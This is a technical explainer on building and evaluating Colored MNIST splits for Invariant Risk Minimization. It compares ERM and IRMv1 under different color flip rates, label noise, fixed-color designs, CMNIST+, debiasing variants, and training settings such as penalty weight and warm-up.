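The rules give different answers only on images where digit and color disagree, and these images determine what a network learns. There are 7,500 of them at $p_e = 0.1$, where color matches the label on 75%, and 8,750 at $p_e = 0.2$, where it matches on 57%. In the test environment, color matches the label on fewer than 4% of such images. ERM pools the two training environments, where color matches on 65% of these images overall, so it still favors color.

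### What each setting does

The label noise makes color a stronger cue than the digit. Among images where the two disagree, color matches the label more often when $\alpha(1 - p_e) > (1 - \alpha)p_e$, which simplifies to $p_e < \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, both training environments satisfy this. ERM trains on the pooled data, so the relevant color flip rate is the mean over that data, which is 0.15 in the original.

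Choe and colleagues varied these settings in several experiments, each with ten runs and a test flip rate of 0.9. The table gives mean test-environment accuracy in percent.

| Training flip rates | Mean flip rate | Label noise | ERM | IRMv1 | Grayscale baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 19.6 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 28.5 | 70.1 | not given |
| 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 61.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
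| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 97.9 |

As the mean flip rate rises, color predicts the label less well and ERM improves. At a mean of 0.40, the best guess always follows the digit, so an ideal ERM predictor would score 75% in the test. The trained network scored well below that. Its training accuracy was 81.5%, more than any rule based on digit class and color can reach, so it had memorized some noisy labels. Color probably also swayed its predictions on digits it had trouble recognizing. IRMv1 matched the grayscale baseline here, so IRM still helped even though color was the weaker cue.

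Without label noise, the ranking reversed and ERM beat IRMv1 by 1.7 points, even though IRMv1 trained for 10,000 steps instead of the usual 500. ERM still lost about five points because of color, and IRMv1 did not recover them. Choe and colleagues suggest that the difference in color between the environments was too small compared with such a strong digit cue. The penalty itself is another likely reason. A network that classifies nearly every training image correctly and with high confidence has a loss close to zero in each environment. Rescaling its outputs hardly changes that loss, so the IRMv1 gradients are close to zero whatever features the network uses.

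The reversed test environment exposes reliance on color. A color-only rule scores $1 - p_e$, so a test at $p_e = 0.15$ would give it 85%, above the digit-only rule. But a network can do badly on the reversed test even if it has learned the digit shapes. In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) ran the original setup and also tested the trained networks on gray digits. ERM scored 14.0% on the reversed colors and 71.0% on gray digits, so the network had learned the shapes but relied on color when it was present. IRM scored 65.6% and 66.1%, nearly the same with and without color, as an invariant predictor should.

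Test accuracy can also make a method look better than it is. A rule that always predicts the opposite of what the training colors indicate scores 90% in the test environment and only 10% to 20% in training, so any test accuracy clearly above 75% is a sign of reversed color use. Smaller effects are harder to spot. One version of the penalty that Ramé and colleagues propose scored 73.8% on reversed colors but 70.0% on gray digits, which suggests that reversed color was helping it slightly. Testing on gray digits takes little extra work and helps show whether a method's accuracy comes from shape or from reversed color.

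The mix of digits and the share of each label are the same in every environment, which makes the benchmark easier than it may appear. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that methods that match the distribution of features across environments, separately for each label, could therefore solve the task about as well as IRM. Those methods would fail if the mix of digits changed. Doing well on Colored MNIST is thus weak evidence that IRM is better than these methods.

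### The gap between the flip rates

IRM can detect that color is unstable only from the gap between the two training flip rates. To measure how large a gap IRMv1 needs, Choe and colleagues widened it while keeping the mean flip rate at 0.2. A gap of 0.1, for example, means rates of 0.25 and 0.15. They kept label noise at 0.25 and ran ten trials for each setting.

IRMv1 beat ERM as soon as the gap was above zero. It did better than chance starting at a gap of 0.05, and its accuracy kept rising with the gap until it approached the grayscale baseline's 70.6%.

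The design is good because the pooled data depend only on the mean flip rate, so their distribution is the same at every gap. ERM's training problem is therefore essentially unchanged, and IRMv1's improvement must come from the division into environments. A wide gap makes the difference easier to detect, but a gap above 0.1 also raises one environment's flip rate above 0.25, where the digit is already the better cue.

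The two-bit model shows why small gaps are hard. With a mean flip rate of 0.2, the best color-only predictor under squared loss is $0.6 \cdot X_2$. Write $g$ for the gap. The gradients from the earlier formula are then $+0.6g$ and $-0.6g$, and the sum of their squares is

$$(0.6g)^2 + (0.6g)^2 = 0.72\,g^2$$

Halving the gap cuts the penalty on this predictor to a quarter. Before multiplication by $\lambda$, the penalty is 0.0072 at a gap of 0.1 and 0.0018 at a gap of 0.05, so $\lambda$ has to be four times as large to keep the weighted penalty the same. Chance differences between the environments do not shrink with the gap, so they matter more as it narrows.

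The original gap of 0.1 is therefore fairly demanding. For a basic check that an IRM implementation works, a builder could start with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3. Their mean is still below the label noise, so ERM still fails, and the penalty on color is about four times as large as it would be with the same mean and a gap of 0.1.

### Names and sizes that differ between papers

Papers name the same three environments in at least three ways. The numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 are flip rates. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also use them in DomainBed, the software testbed they released with their comparison. Many papers that use DomainBed instead give the share of images whose color matches the label. *Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization* (2023) lists "90%, 80%, 10%" and calls these numbers the correlation strength, while *HMOE* (2022) lists "+90%, +80%, −90%". None of these numbers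 is the statistical correlation, which is $1 - 2p_e$ for flip rate $p_e$ when label and color take the values +1 and −1.

| Flip rate $p_e$ | Color matches label | Name in *HMOE* | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | +90% | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 80% | +80% | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 10% | −90% | −0.8 |

The conventions are easy to mix up. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists the environments as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 but describes these numbers as the correlation of the label with color. Taken literally, that would make color almost useless in the 0.1 environment, where it is the strongest cue. Choe and colleagues make a similar slip in their construction steps, which give $p_e$ as the probability of the matching color, whereas the rest of the paper uses $1 - p_e$. With two colors, the slip is harmless if the code applies it to every environment, because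 it only swaps the names of the colors. If the code applies it only to the training environments, each label has the same majority color in all three environments, and ERM looks excellent.

The number and size of the images also vary. The 50,000 images described above are split into two environments of 25,000. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) uses 30,000 per training environment, which takes all of MNIST's official training images, and 10,000 for the test. DomainBed's version has 70,000 images, or about 23,300 per environment if they are evenly divided, and reserves a fifth of each environment for choosing settings. Its images are 28 by 28 pixels, while Choe and colleagues shrink theirs to 14 by 14.

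DomainBed holds out each environment in turn and often reports only the average, so its scores need particular care. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that its experimental settings are completely different from the original ones. For Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, *HMOE* lists accuracies of 72.3%, 73.1% and 10.4% on the three held-out environments. The average of 51.9% looks like guessing, but none of the three accuracies is close to it.

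With the 90% environment held out, the training flip rates are 0.2 and 0.9, and color predicts the label correctly on 45% of the pooled images. With the 80% environment held out, it does so on exactly half. Color is of little or no use in either pooled set, so an ordinary network learns the digit. Only holding out the reversed environment reproduces the problem that Colored MNIST was built to pose.

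A dataset with this name may not have separate training environments. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) follows the same steps but uses a single training set with a flip rate of 0.1 and a test set with a flip rate of 0.9. This is a reasonable test for methods that work without environments, but IRM would have no difference between training environments to use. "Extended Colored MNIST" also has two meanings. Choe and colleagues use the name for their family of adjustable settings, and another group uses it for a version with a third color channel, described below.

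### More classes, colored backgrounds and other variants

The recipe extends to more than two labels. Choe and colleagues built a five-class version, in which each label covers two neighboring digits, and a ten-class version with one label per digit. Each class has its own color, stored in its own input channel. Ordinary mixed colors such as yellow would link classes that should be unrelated, because yellow shares channels with both red and green. The table shows their results in percent.

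| Classes | ERM, test | IRMv1, training | IRMv1, test | Grayscale baseline, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6 | 71.4 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 82.2 | 62.0 | 71.7 |
| 10 | 39.2 | 83.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |

IRMv1 still beats ERM by about 20 points, but its accuracy falls as the number of classes grows, while the grayscale baseline's does not. With a quarter of the labels corrupted, a digit-only rule cannot exceed 75% accuracy in training without memorizing, and the grayscale networks reached only 73.2%. IRMv1's training accuracy of above 82% therefore suggests that it was still using color. Choe and colleagues guess that the penalty becomes less effective when it sums squared gradients over more outputs.

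With more than two colors, the builder has to decide how to choose the wrong color when "flipping". If the ten-class version picks at random among the nine wrong colors, a flip rate of 0.9 puts each of the ten colors on 10% of the images of every class. Color then carries no information about the class in that test environment, so the test is neutral instead of reversed. A misleading test needs a fixed rule, such as giving each class the color of the next one. The slip about $p_e$ is also no longer harmless, because treating 0.1 as the probability of the matching color and spreading the rest evenly removes the color cue from that training environment.

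Coloring the background instead of the digit is a smaller change. The counts stay the same, and color should be at least as easy to learn as before because the background covers most of the image. Alesiani and colleagues built both versions, with odd and even digits as the two classes and the usual noise and flip rates. They made similar sets from Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and EMNIST (letters). Their accuracies are not comparable with the ones above, because they trained their networks on the environments one after another, whereas IRM needs them together.

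*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varies both rotation and color flip rate across a grid of environments. Environments in the same row share a rotation angle and differ only in flip rate, while those in different rows also differ in rotation. At a flip rate of 0, the noisy label completely determines color, and at 0.5 the two are independent.

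*When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) adds a blue channel to Colored MNIST that is either on or off. When blue is off, a quarter of the labels are flipped, as in the original. When it is on, three quarters are flipped, so the best guess is the opposite of what the digit suggests. How often blue is on varies between environments, but these flip rates stay the same. The best invariant predictor therefore uses the digit together with blue and ignores red and green. It scores 75% in every environment, while a digit-only rule can fall to 25%. IRM scored 43.0% in its worst environment on this version, against 59.2% on the original, and ERM scored about 17% on both. This variant exposes methods that succeed on Colored MNIST only by discarding all color.

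### Checks on a finished split

A few checks catch most construction errors before any IRM training starts.

1. Count the four groups in each environment and compare them with the expected numbers. With independent random flips, the group of 16,875 has a standard deviation of about 74 images and the group of 625 one of about 25. A count several standard deviations away points to a bug.

2. Measure the label noise in each environment, separately for each digit. Chance alone makes the rates differ a little, and that can matter if the color gap is small. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) removes most of this variation by flipping a fixed, rounded number of labels within each digit.

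3. Among the images with label 1, compare the share of red ones for high and low digits. The two shares should be equal, about 90% each at $p_e = 0.1$. If they are 90% and 10%, the code drew the color from the clean label.

4. Confirm that no image appears in two environments, unless that is intended. *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, which uses a marker in place of color, includes a version in which all four training environments contain the same digits with the same label flips, and another in which the images are all different. Several training methods kept the digit and dropped the marker over a broad range of penalty settings when the images were identical. If IRM works on repeated images but fails on separate ones, chance differences between the environments are a likely cause.

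5. Compare the two colors pixel by pixel. Each image should have one empty channel, and red and green digits should be equally bright. Make the grayscale baseline from the original images or by adding the two channels. The standard conversion from color to gray weights green about twice as heavily as red, which would leave the color readable as brightness.

6. Train the grayscale baseline and an ERM network. On the original settings, grayscale networks reach 71% to 73% in the test environment, and published ERM scores run from about 10% to 20%. An ERM score above 50% means that color is not the dominant cue, and the most likely culprits are missing label noise, a test environment that is not reversed, or colors drawn from the clean label.

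## Building a split with one fixed color per label

In a *fixed-color split*, all images with the same label have the same color within an environment. For example, every image labeled 1 could be red and every image labeled 0 green. In the two-bit model, with digit class $X_1$, color $X_2$ and label $Y$, the color flip rate is then exactly 0 or 1. This split is simpler to build than the mixed-color one, but when every environment has fixed colors, IRM and ERM end up with the same predictor if both methods weight the environments equally. This happens even though the split looks like a harder test because color predicts the label perfectly. The reason depends on the design.

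### The same colors in every environment

If both training environments have a flip rate of 0, the predictor $\Phi = X_2$ equals the label on every image, so its loss is zero. The gradient of a color-only predictor $c \cdot X_2$, which was $c^2 - c(1 - 2p_e)$, becomes $c^2 - c$, which is zero at $c = 1$. The IRMv1 objective is therefore zero at every penalty weight. No predictor can do better, because neither the loss nor the penalty is ever negative. ERM and IRM both select the color predictor, which is wrong on every image if the colors are swapped at test time.

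Label noise doesn't change this. Color follows the final label, even when that label has been flipped, so a color rule makes no training errors while a digit rule gets a quarter of the images wrong.

If the code takes the color from the clean label instead, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are equal on every training image. With $\alpha = 0.25$, every predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ with $a + b = 0.5$ then gives the same outputs and has zero gradient. Nothing in the training data distinguishes digit from color, so the test result depends on which one the network learns, which will probably be color. *REPAIR* (2019) describes a version of MNIST with a different color for each digit class, so either the digit or the color identifies the class. A convolutional network trained on it did poorly on ordinary gray digits.

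Training on such a split can still produce a gap between IRM and ERM, for a reason unrelated to invariance. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for $c \cdot X_2$ is $-c/(1 + e^c)$. It is zero at $c = 0$ and shrinks again for large $c$, but in between its square reaches 0.078. At $\lambda = 1000$ the penalty therefore rises to about 78 per environment before it falls, while the loss can drop by at most 0.69. A network that starts with outputs near zero may stay there, learning neither color nor digit, and score about 50% on swapped colors, where ERM scores 0%.

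Mixing the colors does not fix the problem if the ratio is the same in every environment. With flip rates of 0.1 and 0.1, the two environments are like random halves of one dataset, so IRM and ERM learn the same predictor. Both output ±0.93 when digit and color agree. When they disagree, both follow the color and output ±0.50, so both have 10% accuracy when the flip rate is 0.9.

Changing the rates to 0 and 0.2 gives one environment a fixed color per label but leaves the pooled distribution unchanged, so ERM learns the same predictor.

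| Flip rates | ERM output, digit and color agree | ERM output, they disagree | Total training loss | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | ±1 | ±1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | ±0.93 | ±0.50 | 0.321 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 0.2 | ±0.93 | ±0.50 | 0.321 | −0.112 and +0.112 |

In the last row the penalty has something to act on. To see where it leads, take any weighted sum $aX_1 + bX_2$ and write $B = 1 - 2p_e$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, its gradient is

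$$a^2 + b^2 + abB - \tfrac12 a - bB$$

If this is zero at two different values of $B$, subtracting one equation from the other gives $b(a - 1) = 0$. Setting $a = 1$ leaves $b^2 + \tfrac12 = 0$, which has no solution, so $b$ must be zero. The only useful predictor left is $0.5 \cdot X_1$, which uses only the digit. The argument requires only that the two flip rates differ, so it still holds when one environment has fixed colors and the other has a different flip rate. The digit-only predictor ranks above the ERM predictor once $\lambda$ exceeds about 17, compared with 87 for the original rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

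### Colors that belong to one label

Varying the color ratios also fails if each color goes with only one label. Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, gave each digit two colors of its own and tried IRM on two labels. Their first version had four environments, one for each pairing of a color from the first label with a color from the second. Their second version had two environments, both with all four colors. Each label's two colors appeared in a 60:40 ratio in one environment and 40:60 in the other.

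IRM was expected to apply to this problem, at least in theory. With the code from the original IRM paper, IRM did no better than ERM in either version, although the grayscale baseline worked perfectly. Replacing the fully connected network with a convolutional one did not help.

Suppose label 1 images are red or orange and label 0 images are green or blue. The rule "red or orange means 1" is then correct on every image in every environment, so it has zero loss and zero penalty. Changing the ratio of the two colors within a label from 60:40 to 40:60 doesn't affect this, because IRM compares the average label among images of each color, and that average stays the same.

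### Colors swapped between two environments

Another option is to reverse the colors between environments. In the first, label 1 is red and label 0 is green ($p_e = 0$). In the second, label 1 is green and label 0 is red ($p_e = 1$). The relationship between color and label now varies as much as possible, and IRM easily rejects color because the gradients of $c \cdot X_2$, which are $c^2 - c$ and $c^2 + c$, are both zero only at $c = 0$.

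ERM rejects color as well. The product $X_2Y$ is always +1 in the first environment and always −1 in the second, so with equal sizes its pooled average is zero. The pooled loss of $aX_1 + bX_2$ works out to

$$\tfrac12\,(a^2 + b^2 - a + 1)$$

which is lowest at $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. ERM thus learns $0.5 \cdot X_1$, scores 75% at any flip rate, and already has zero penalty. The same happens with any two flip rates that average 0.5.

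If the two environments differ in size, color predicts the label again in the pooled data. When the first environment supplies a share $s$ of the images, the pooled flip rate is $1 - s$. ERM follows color when that rate is below the label noise of 0.25, which requires the larger environment to have more than three quarters of the data.

| Share of larger environment | ERM output, digit and color agree | ERM output, they disagree | Accuracy, larger | Accuracy, smaller |
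|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±0.50 | ±0.50, follows digit | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | ±0.75 | ±0.13, follows digit | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | ±0.85 | ±0.14, follows color | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | ±0.93 | ±0.50, follows color | 100% | 0% |

At a share of 70%, ERM has 75% accuracy in both environments, so accuracy doesn't show the problem. Its squared loss is 0.18 in the larger environment and 0.67 in the smaller, because color already affects the confidence of its predictions.

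With a 90/10 split, IRM still learns the digit and appears to beat ERM easily, because its formula adds up the average loss of each environment and so counts a small environment as much as a large one. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the penalty and still gives the same digit-only predictor. A fair comparison has to give ERM the same weights, for example by drawing equally many images from each environment in every batch, and this removes the gap.

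### A separate palette for each environment

A builder might also use red and green in one environment and blue and yellow in the other, so that no color occurs in both. If each label has one fixed color per environment, a network can learn which label goes with each of the four colors, reaching zero loss and zero penalty.

Mixing the colors within each palette doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the flip rate is 0.1 for red and green and 0.2 for blue and yellow. A network can identify the environment from the palette and use the best predictor for each, which combines digit and color. The losses are 0.161 and 0.264, totaling 0.425, and both gradients are zero. The digit-only predictor has a total loss of 0.750, so the IRM objective is lower for the predictor that relies on color at any penalty weight.

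The same reasoning applies to any dataset in which identical images always come from the same environment, including the split by color described earlier. The best prediction for the pooled data is then also the best one within each environment, so the ERM solution meets the IRM constraint exactly.

In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues discuss environments whose inputs do not overlap. One character hopes that a simple rule that holds in each environment separately may also hold in regions nobody has observed. A linear classifier on fixed features might justify that hope, but a network that learns its own features can treat each palette separately and still have a simple last layer.

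Testing on new colors does not fix this design either, because training does not determine how a network responds to a color it has never seen. In the main experiment by Galstyan and colleagues, which used the digits 5, 6 and 9, an ordinary network reached perfect accuracy on the training colors. Its accuracy was sometimes better than chance on new colors, but always worse than chance when the training colors moved to different digits. Swapping the training colors between digits is therefore a more reliable test of whether a network depends on color.

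### CMNIST+

In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built Colored MNIST Plus (CMNIST+) to show this weakness in practice. The dataset uses three colors and keeps the 25% label noise. Its two training environments differ in their main colors and in how common each label is. A parameter $\rho$ sets the strength of the color cue.

| Environment | Share with label 1 | Color of label 1 | Color of label 0 |
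|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 90% | green with probability $\rho$ | red with probability $\rho$ |
| Second training | 10% | blue with probability $\rho$ | red with probability $\rho$ |
| Test | 50% | 80% red, 10% green, 10% blue | 20% red, 40% green, 40% blue |

In training, the two remaining colors split the remaining probability equally. At $\rho = 0.9$, about 82% of the first environment is green and about 82% of the second is red, so a green image comes from the first environment with probability 0.94. A model can guess the environment from the color and then predict that environment's usual label. Guo and colleagues calculate that this rule scores 88% in training and 35% in the test. Predicting the label directly from color scores 92.5% in training and 20% in the test, and using the digit scores 75% in both.

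They argue that a network avoids the penalty if its features encode the environment, because few feature values then occur in both environments. A small overlap remains, since 5% of the images in the second environment are green, but the scalar penalty averages over all images, so a mismatch on these rare ones adds little to it.

The proposed fix adds a second penalty to IRMv1, which pushes the features of images with the same label to have the same distribution in both environments. This penalizes features that reveal the environment. One version, IRM-MMD, measures the difference between the two distributions with maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance. The other, IRM-ACDM, trains a second network to predict the environment from the features and the label, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail. The table gives mean test accuracy over ten runs, with settings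 chosen on held-out data from the training environments.

| Method | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 0.85$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRM-MMD | 67.1% | 58.5% | 49.0% |
| IRM-ACDM | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| IRM-ACDM without the IRM penalty | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| Grayscale baseline | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The combination clearly outperforms either penalty alone at $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.85, but adds nothing at 0.9. IRM stays well ahead of ERM throughout, even though its accuracy falls to chance level.

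It is less certain that missing overlap causes that fall, because CMNIST+ also breaks the stability condition. Guo and colleagues label the digits 0 to 4 as 1, add label noise, and then assign images to the training environments according to the noisy label. As a result, 96% of these digits have label 1 in the first environment and only 25% in the second. The digit-only predictor is therefore not invariant across the training environments, so the exact IRM constraint rules it out.

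They did try balancing the two labels within each environment by repeating images of the rarer one, which makes the digit's relation to the label stable again. Accuracy did not improve, and the equal-ratio problem offers a simple explanation. If green and blue are treated as one color, "not red", then at $\rho = 0.9$, 95% of images with label 1 and 10% of images with label 0 are not red in both environments. The cue "red or not red" is therefore stable in training, so IRM's criterion does not rule it out. It is right 92.5% of the time in training but only 20% of the time in the test. This would happen even if every color were common in both environments.

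A two-color version has the opposite problem, because pooling its environments cancels the color cue. In the first environment, label 1 makes up 90% of the images, and green appears on 90% of label 1 images and 10% of label 0 images. In the second, label 1 makes up 10% of the images, and green appears on 10% of label 1 images and 90% of label 0 images. Over both environments together, 82% of the images with each label are green, so ERM should learn the digit, as it does with swapped colors. This version was considered but set aside for a different reason. A color rule would score 50% in a test environment midway between the two, which makes failures hard to see.

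### Ten digits in ten colors

Research on *debiasing*, which tries to stop networks from relying on easy but misleading cues, has its own colored-digit datasets. They have ten labels, one per digit, and a matching color for each. Nearly all training images have the matching color, so these datasets are close to a fixed-color split. The few exceptions are called *bias-conflicting* images.

*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) introduced Biased MNIST, which colors the background and gives 99% to 99.9% of training images the color assigned to their digit. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) colored the digits themselves, with small random variations in shade, and gave 95% to 99.5% of training images the assigned color. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues,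 2021) used the same range. All three tested on images whose color is unrelated to the digit, so predicting the digit from color alone gives 10% accuracy.

The table gives ERM's accuracy on those test images. The counts assume 60,000 training images, the number Nam and colleagues report. With ten digits and ten colors, there are 90 possible mismatched pairs.

| Matching color | Exceptions | Exceptions per mismatched pair | Bahng and colleagues | Nam and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
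|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,000 | 33 | | 77.6% | 82.2% |
| 98% | 1,200 | 13 | | 62.3% | 65.9% |
| 99% | 600 | 6.7 | 89.1% | 50.3% | 52.1% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 3.3 | 72.1% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| 99.7% | 180 | 2 | 33.4% | | |
| 99.9% | 60 | 0.7 | 10.4% | | |

When 99.9% of images have the matching color, there are six exceptions per digit, and ERM does barely better than a rule that uses only color. At 99%, the scores range from 50% to 89%, so the share of matching colors alone does not determine the difficulty. The first group used a convolutional network and the other two used small fully connected ones, which may explain much of the gap.

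ERM fails here for a different reason than on the original Colored MNIST. These datasets have no label noise, so the digit is the better cue. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) points out that recognizing the digit is the only rule that classifies both the matching images and the exceptions correctly. ERM would find this rule with unlimited data, but in practice color is easier to learn. Nam and colleagues showed this by training networks to name either the digit or the color, with the two matched in 99% of training images. Networks trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the color link. Networks trained to name the color scored 99.97%, compared with 100%, even though digit shape was an equally misleading cue.

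During training, the loss on matching images quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it began to fall. By then, a network can memorize the exceptions one by one instead of learning shapes from them.

Repeating the same exceptions helps less than having more distinct ones. Lee and colleagues filled half of each batch with exceptions from the 99% dataset and reached 67.2% accuracy. When they drew exceptions from the larger pool in the 95% dataset, they reached 78.0% with only about two per batch of 256.

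None of these datasets comes with environments, because the methods they were built to test do not use any. Learning from Failure, for example, trains one network to rely on the easy cue and then gives more weight to the images which that network gets wrong, so nobody has to record the colors. The obvious ways of making environments from such a dataset fail:

- A random split gives both halves the same share of matching colors, which is the equal-ratio case.
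- The 100 combinations of digit and color, which some competing methods use as groups, each contain a single label, so they are no more useful than a split by label.
- Putting matching images in one environment and exceptions in the other resembles the swapped design with very unequal sizes, from 19 to 1 up to 999 to 1. IRM's equal weighting would then multiply the influence of each exception by the same factor. *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (2023) attributes the poor results of one reweighting method to overfitting on such scarce images.

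Turning the ten-color design into a usable IRM test would require two training sets with different shares of matching colors and enough label noise to make the digit a weaker cue than color. The result would be a mixed-color split with more classes.

### Fixed and mixed designs compared

The last two rows of the table describe published experiments and datasets. The other rows assume unlimited data, 25% label noise and a penalty weight large enough to enforce the constraint.

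| Design | ERM learns | IRM learns | Is the comparison informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fixed colors everywhere (0 and 0) | Color | Color | No, both fail when colors are swapped |
| Equal skewed ratios (0.1 and 0.1) | Mostly color | The same as ERM | No, both fail |
| Each color belongs to one label | Color | Color | No, both fail |
| Fixed colors swapped, equal sizes (0 and 1) | Digit | Digit | No, both score 75% |
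| Fixed colors swapped, sizes 90/10 | Mostly color if pooled, digit if weighted equally | Digit | No, the weighting explains the gap |
| Separate palette per environment | Digit and color, separately for each palette | The same as ERM | No, both rely on color |
| One fixed, one mixed (0 and 0.2) | Mostly color | Digit | Yes |
| Mixed, different ratios (0.1 and 0.2) | Mostly color | Digit | Yes |
| CMNIST+ | Mostly color | Digit and color, more color as $\rho$ rises | Partly, because the digit's relation to the label changes too |
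| Ten digits in ten colors | More color as exceptions get rarer | Not applicable without environments | No |

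## Training IRM and choosing which model to report

Even on a well-built mixed-color split, IRM's score depends heavily on how the experimenter trains the network and which version they report. The effect is larger on the reversed colors alone than in the DomainBed averages given earlier. On those colors, IRM scored 65.2% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz picked the network by its test accuracy, and 10.1% when they picked from the same networks by accuracy on held-out training data.

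### The original training run

Ramé and colleagues reused the original code for their own experiments and list the settings behind the 2019 result. The values are odd because they came from a random search over 50 trials.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | three fully connected layers, 390 hidden units |
| Optimizer | Adam, learning rate 0.00049 |
| Batch | 25,000 images, a whole training environment |
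| Length | 501 steps |
| Penalty weight $\lambda$, first 190 steps | low |
| Penalty weight $\lambda$, remaining steps | 91,257 |
| Penalty on large network weights | 0.0011 |

In outline, the training loop looks like this:

```
for step = 0 to 500:
    lam = 91257 if step >= 190 else a low value
    for each training environment e:
        out    = network(all images in e)
        loss_e = mean cross-entropy of (w * out) against the labels, at w = 1
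        g_e    = derivative of loss_e with respect to w
    objective = sum of loss_e + lam * sum of g_e^2 + weight penalty
    update the network with Adam, leaving w at 1
```

Every batch contains all the images of an environment, so one step is one full pass over the data. The first 190 steps are the *warm-up*, when the network trains almost as it would under ERM.

The jump in $\lambda$ makes the penalty's gradients many times larger. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which limits the effect on step size, but plain gradient descent would take far larger steps. The short example program by Arjovsky and colleagues, which uses plain gradient descent on a regression problem, avoids this by multiplying the loss by 0.00001 and leaving the penalty as it is. This is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to 100,000 and dividing the whole objective by 100,000, so the best solution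 doesn't change.

### Why the penalty weight is so large

The two-bit model shows why a small $\lambda$ fails. The color-only predictor $0.7 \cdot X_2$ has a mean loss of 0.255 over the two training environments, and its squared gradient is 0.0049 in each. The digit-only predictor $0.5 \cdot X_1$ has a loss of 0.375 and no penalty. They tie when

$$0.255 + 0.0049\,\lambda = 0.375, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{0.120}{0.0049} \approx 24$$

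Below that value, the color predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the digit predictor, despite its penalty. Above it, the digit predictor has the lower objective, but mixtures of digit and color can still have a lower objective than either. The next table gives the weighted sum $aX_1 + bX_2$ with the lowest IRMv1 objective at several values of $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Digit weight $a$ | Color weight $b$ | Output when digit and color disagree |
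|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.31, follows color |
| 24 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.08, follows color |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15, follows digit |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.44, follows digit |
| 91,257 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50, follows digit |

At $\lambda = 100$ the best predictor already follows the digit whenever the two cues disagree, so it would score 75% on reversed colors. But the margin is small, and the two-bit model assumes that the network recognizes every digit perfectly. A real network has only a weak digit signal for a badly written 4 or 9, so a color weight of 0.35 can determine the prediction.

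For large $\lambda$ the color weight is roughly $105/\lambda$, so a $\lambda$ of a few thousand should make it negligible. By this calculation, 91,257 is higher than necessary. The calculation uses squared loss, but the network was trained with cross-entropy, so only the orders of magnitude apply to the network.

### Warm-up and collapse

A large $\lambda$ keeps a network's outputs near zero if they start there, as it can on a fixed-color split. The digit-only predictor $d \cdot X_1$ has zero gradient at $d = 0$ and at $d = 0.5$ but not in between. At $d = 0.25$ the squared gradient is 0.0039, so with $\lambda = 91{,}257$ the penalty is about 356. The network would have to pass through this penalty to get from $d = 0$ to $d = 0.5$, which lowers the loss by only 0.125.

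*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent programmer's attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST result, describes this as the most common failure. The network gave the same output for every image, accuracy stuck at 50% in all environments, and training never recovered. When the penalty was too low, the network instead behaved like ERM, with over 80% accuracy in training and about 10% in testing.

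Warm-up helps because the network's outputs are no longer near zero when the penalty starts to dominate the loss. In the two-bit model, the network is by then near the ERM solution, $0.29 \cdot X_1 + 0.60 \cdot X_2$. From there, shifting weight from color to digit while keeping the overall scale right lowers the penalty steadily to zero. Shrinking all the outputs also leads to zero penalty, but it first raises the penalty, to about eleven times its starting value at half size, so gradient descent shifts weight to the digit instead.

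A real optimizer takes finite steps, so it can still jump into the trap, and the length of the warm-up matters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a well-chosen amount of ERM training beforehand improved results by about 15 points. The programmer raised $\lambda$ gradually from zero, while the original code raises it in one jump. Both schedules can work, and the programmer concluded that the important thing is to begin with ERM.

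The accuracies during training usually reveal which problem has occurred:

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Collapse to a constant output | Longer warm-up, slower rise or smaller $\lambda$ |
| Above 80% | 10% to 20% | The penalty is too weak or never switched on | Larger $\lambda$, or an earlier end to the warm-up |
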